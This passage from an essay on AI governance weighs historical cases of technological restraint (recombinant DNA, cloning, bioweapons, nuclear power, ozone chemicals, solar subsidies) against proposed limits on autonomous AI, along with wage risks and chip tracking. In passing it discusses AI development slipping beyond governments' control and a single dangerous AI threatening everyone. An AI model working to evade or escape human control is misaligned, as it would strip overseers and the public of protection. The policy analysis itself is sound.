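That explanation is not very reassuring for a world with advanced AI, because automated police and surveillance could remove the threat. Norway is a more hopeful case because it was a stable democracy before it found oil, so voters could insist on sharing the money. A country would follow the same order if it set up a public fund with a claim on AI profits while its workers still had bargaining power.

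Drago and Barnett disagree less about wages than one might expect. Drago quotes Barnett's 2025 estimate of a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize expects people to live well anyway, on investments, welfare and charity, and points out that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. Drago replies that they do so while governments still need their citizens. The experience of resource-rich countries gives his argument some support, but all of them have always needed human soldiers and officials.

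The series denies that this future is inevitable, and recommends AI that strengthens individuals and spreads power widely. Drago would give each person a model that acts only in that person's interests, and would encourage ways of training AI on many scattered computers. Such distributed training would stop a few companies from controlling AI, but it conflicts with Aguirre's plan because it would also make limits harder for anyone to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists improvements in distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI.

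### Seven cases of restraint and redirection

The Mechanize rule can be tested against technologies that people did give up, limit or steer. The table compares seven of them.

| | What people gave up | Who could check | Substitute | How long it lasted | Resemblance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Colleagues and funders | Other experiments, then safer laboratories | Seven months, then rules that soon loosened | Fairly close |
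| Human cloning | Cloned babies | Doctors and regulators | Fertility treatment | Since the 1990s, as far as anyone knows | Slight |
| Heritable gene editing | Children from edited embryos | Doctors and regulators | Embryo screening, in most cases | One known breach, in 2018 | Slight |
| Biological weapons | A whole class of weapon | No inspectors | Other weapons | Since 1975, with a huge secret breach | Close on secrecy and rivalry |
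| Nuclear power | Many power stations | Almost anyone | Coal and gas | Decades in some countries | Close on size and cost |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nearly all production | Customs officers and air monitors | New chemicals | Since the late 1980s | Close on industrial use |
| Solar energy | Public money spent on subsidies | Governments that paid them | Solar was the substitute | Now mostly competitive without them | Close to the plan for tool AI |

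**Recombinant DNA**, a method of joining genetic material from different organisms, is the closest scientific parallel to AI because it had many uses and eventually made companies a lot of money. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop two types of experiment. The first could produce bacteria with new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that could copy itself, according to *Trust in Science*. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

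In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should go ahead under strict guidelines. American officials revised their guidelines in December 1978. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the new version suggested shifting the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause and agree on safer methods, but poor evidence that they would give up something profitable, because the pause lasted seven months and hardly any company was yet earning money from recombinant DNA.

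Scientists have held back from **human cloning and heritable gene editing** for much longer. They cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has shown that they cloned a human baby. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. The norm survived because few people wanted to follow him. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen embryos instead, and a clinic that broke the rules would risk its licence for a small market. An AI company that broke a limit might gain much more and do harm on a much larger scale.

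The ban on **biological weapons** shows how an agreement without inspection can fail. The treaty came into force on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). It had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme into the early 1990s. Most countries probably complied partly because biological weapons are hard to control and other weapons do more reliable damage. Governments that agreed to limit AI would have less reason to think it useless, and they could hide their work on it if nobody inspected their data centres.

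Nuclear power shows how limits on use can hold back a technology's development. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines the case. The cost of early reactors fell by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs and reduced the number of new plants. Builders then had fewer chances to learn, so costs stayed high. By AI Impacts' account, American safety rules raised construction costs tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power completely.

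Nuclear power stations are hard to build in secret because they are large and take years to finish. AI Impacts doubts that AI would be as easy to spot, since a data centre training a new model can look like one updating a search engine. One country's restraint on nuclear power also did not bind others. France kept building reactors after Italy stopped, and Italians could still buy electricity. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, whereas a single sufficiently dangerous AI could threaten everyone, so a limit on AI that most countries obeyed might not be enough.

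**Ozone-depleting chemicals** are the closest example of a technology that companies gave up almost everywhere. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. After scientists found that the chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it until it covered nearly all production. Members agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. Richer members also helped poorer ones pay for the change.

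Compliance was also unusually easy to check. In 2018 scientists at air-monitoring stations reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Above all, chemical companies could profit from the ban by selling substitutes that did the same job, such as new coolants for refrigerators. A tool that replaces an autonomous agent lacks a feature many customers wanted, because they have to pay somebody to use it.

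### What subsidised solar power suggests

**Solar energy** is Drago's main example, and it matches his plan for AI better than any ban does. Governments subsidized solar panels until manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. The price has fallen by about 20% each time total production has doubled. At that rate, three doublings roughly halve the price and ten cut it by about 90%. Solar power now spreads because it is often the cheapest option, so it no longer depends on every government continuing its subsidies.

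Renewable sources produce about a third of all electricity, though Drago puts their share close to half. That figure is their share of generating capacity, much of which stands idle when the sun or wind is weak. Subsidies created a strong competitor to fossil fuels, but the world still burns huge amounts of coal.

Solar power also had the advantage of competing with coal power, whose price changed little. Suppose a job costs twice as much with an AI tool as with an agent. If the agent's price stayed the same and the tool's price fell as solar's did, the two would cost about the same after the tool's output had doubled three times. But agents are getting cheaper too, and if both prices fell at the same rate, the tool would always cost twice as much.

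Wages make the comparison even harder. If a job costs $80 in wages and $20 in software, free software would save only $20, unless the software also reduced the hours of work. Unlike better solar panels, which don't improve coal plants, progress on tools often helps agents, because both can use the same model.

A subsidy could still work where the person adds something that customers want or that AI lacks. Hospitals could pay for systems that improve a doctor's judgement, and schools for tools that teachers control. The subsidy would work best for tools that are hard to convert into agents, such as AlphaFold and other narrow scientific programs. In most other cases, the government would probably have to keep paying the subsidy.

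### How far the record applies to AI

None of the seven cases involved a general-purpose technology with expected returns to private companies as large as AI's. AI Impacts admits a related doubt about its own cases. Nuclear power might have saved thousands of lives by replacing coal, but no company could have collected most of that benefit, so companies had less incentive to build it than its total value suggests. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers directly.

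Maas is slightly more hopeful. He thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that exist are much better known than those nobody built. For example, American and Soviet officials gave up radiological weapons, and the United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered missiles. When states abandon a project, observers also tend to assume it could never have worked. But he finds that past restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, or when one institution controlled it. AI has profitable uses at every stage, and many companies and countries develop it.

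These differences matter less for narrow limits than for a complete ban. The biologists at Asilomar continued to study genetics, and the countries that signed the Montreal Protocol continued to use refrigerators. If only humans were allowed to authorise military strikes or sentence defendants, societies would give up a small part of AI's value, and they could enforce the rule where those decisions are made. If they banned highly autonomous general systems, they would give up much more and would have to inspect data centres everywhere.

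*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop it from spreading, because copying a technology takes less skill than inventing it and the benefits are already clear. General AI agents already exist, so governments can no longer prevent their invention, but they may still be able to prevent that of superintelligence.

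Sudden technological change can make unusual agreements possible for a short time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws this lesson from the first years of the atomic age, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. Governments took the idea seriously, but the plan failed. Researchers who study it warn that rivals are unlikely to accept a deal that locks in one country's lead. An AI treaty written mainly by the countries with the most chips would face the same difficulty.

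Waiting for clearer evidence is also risky. *The Closing Window* points out that most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast. Nobody knows how many chips outside effective control would be too many, and governments might find out only after the total had passed that number. They could start counting and tracking chips now without first agreeing on whether to limit their use.
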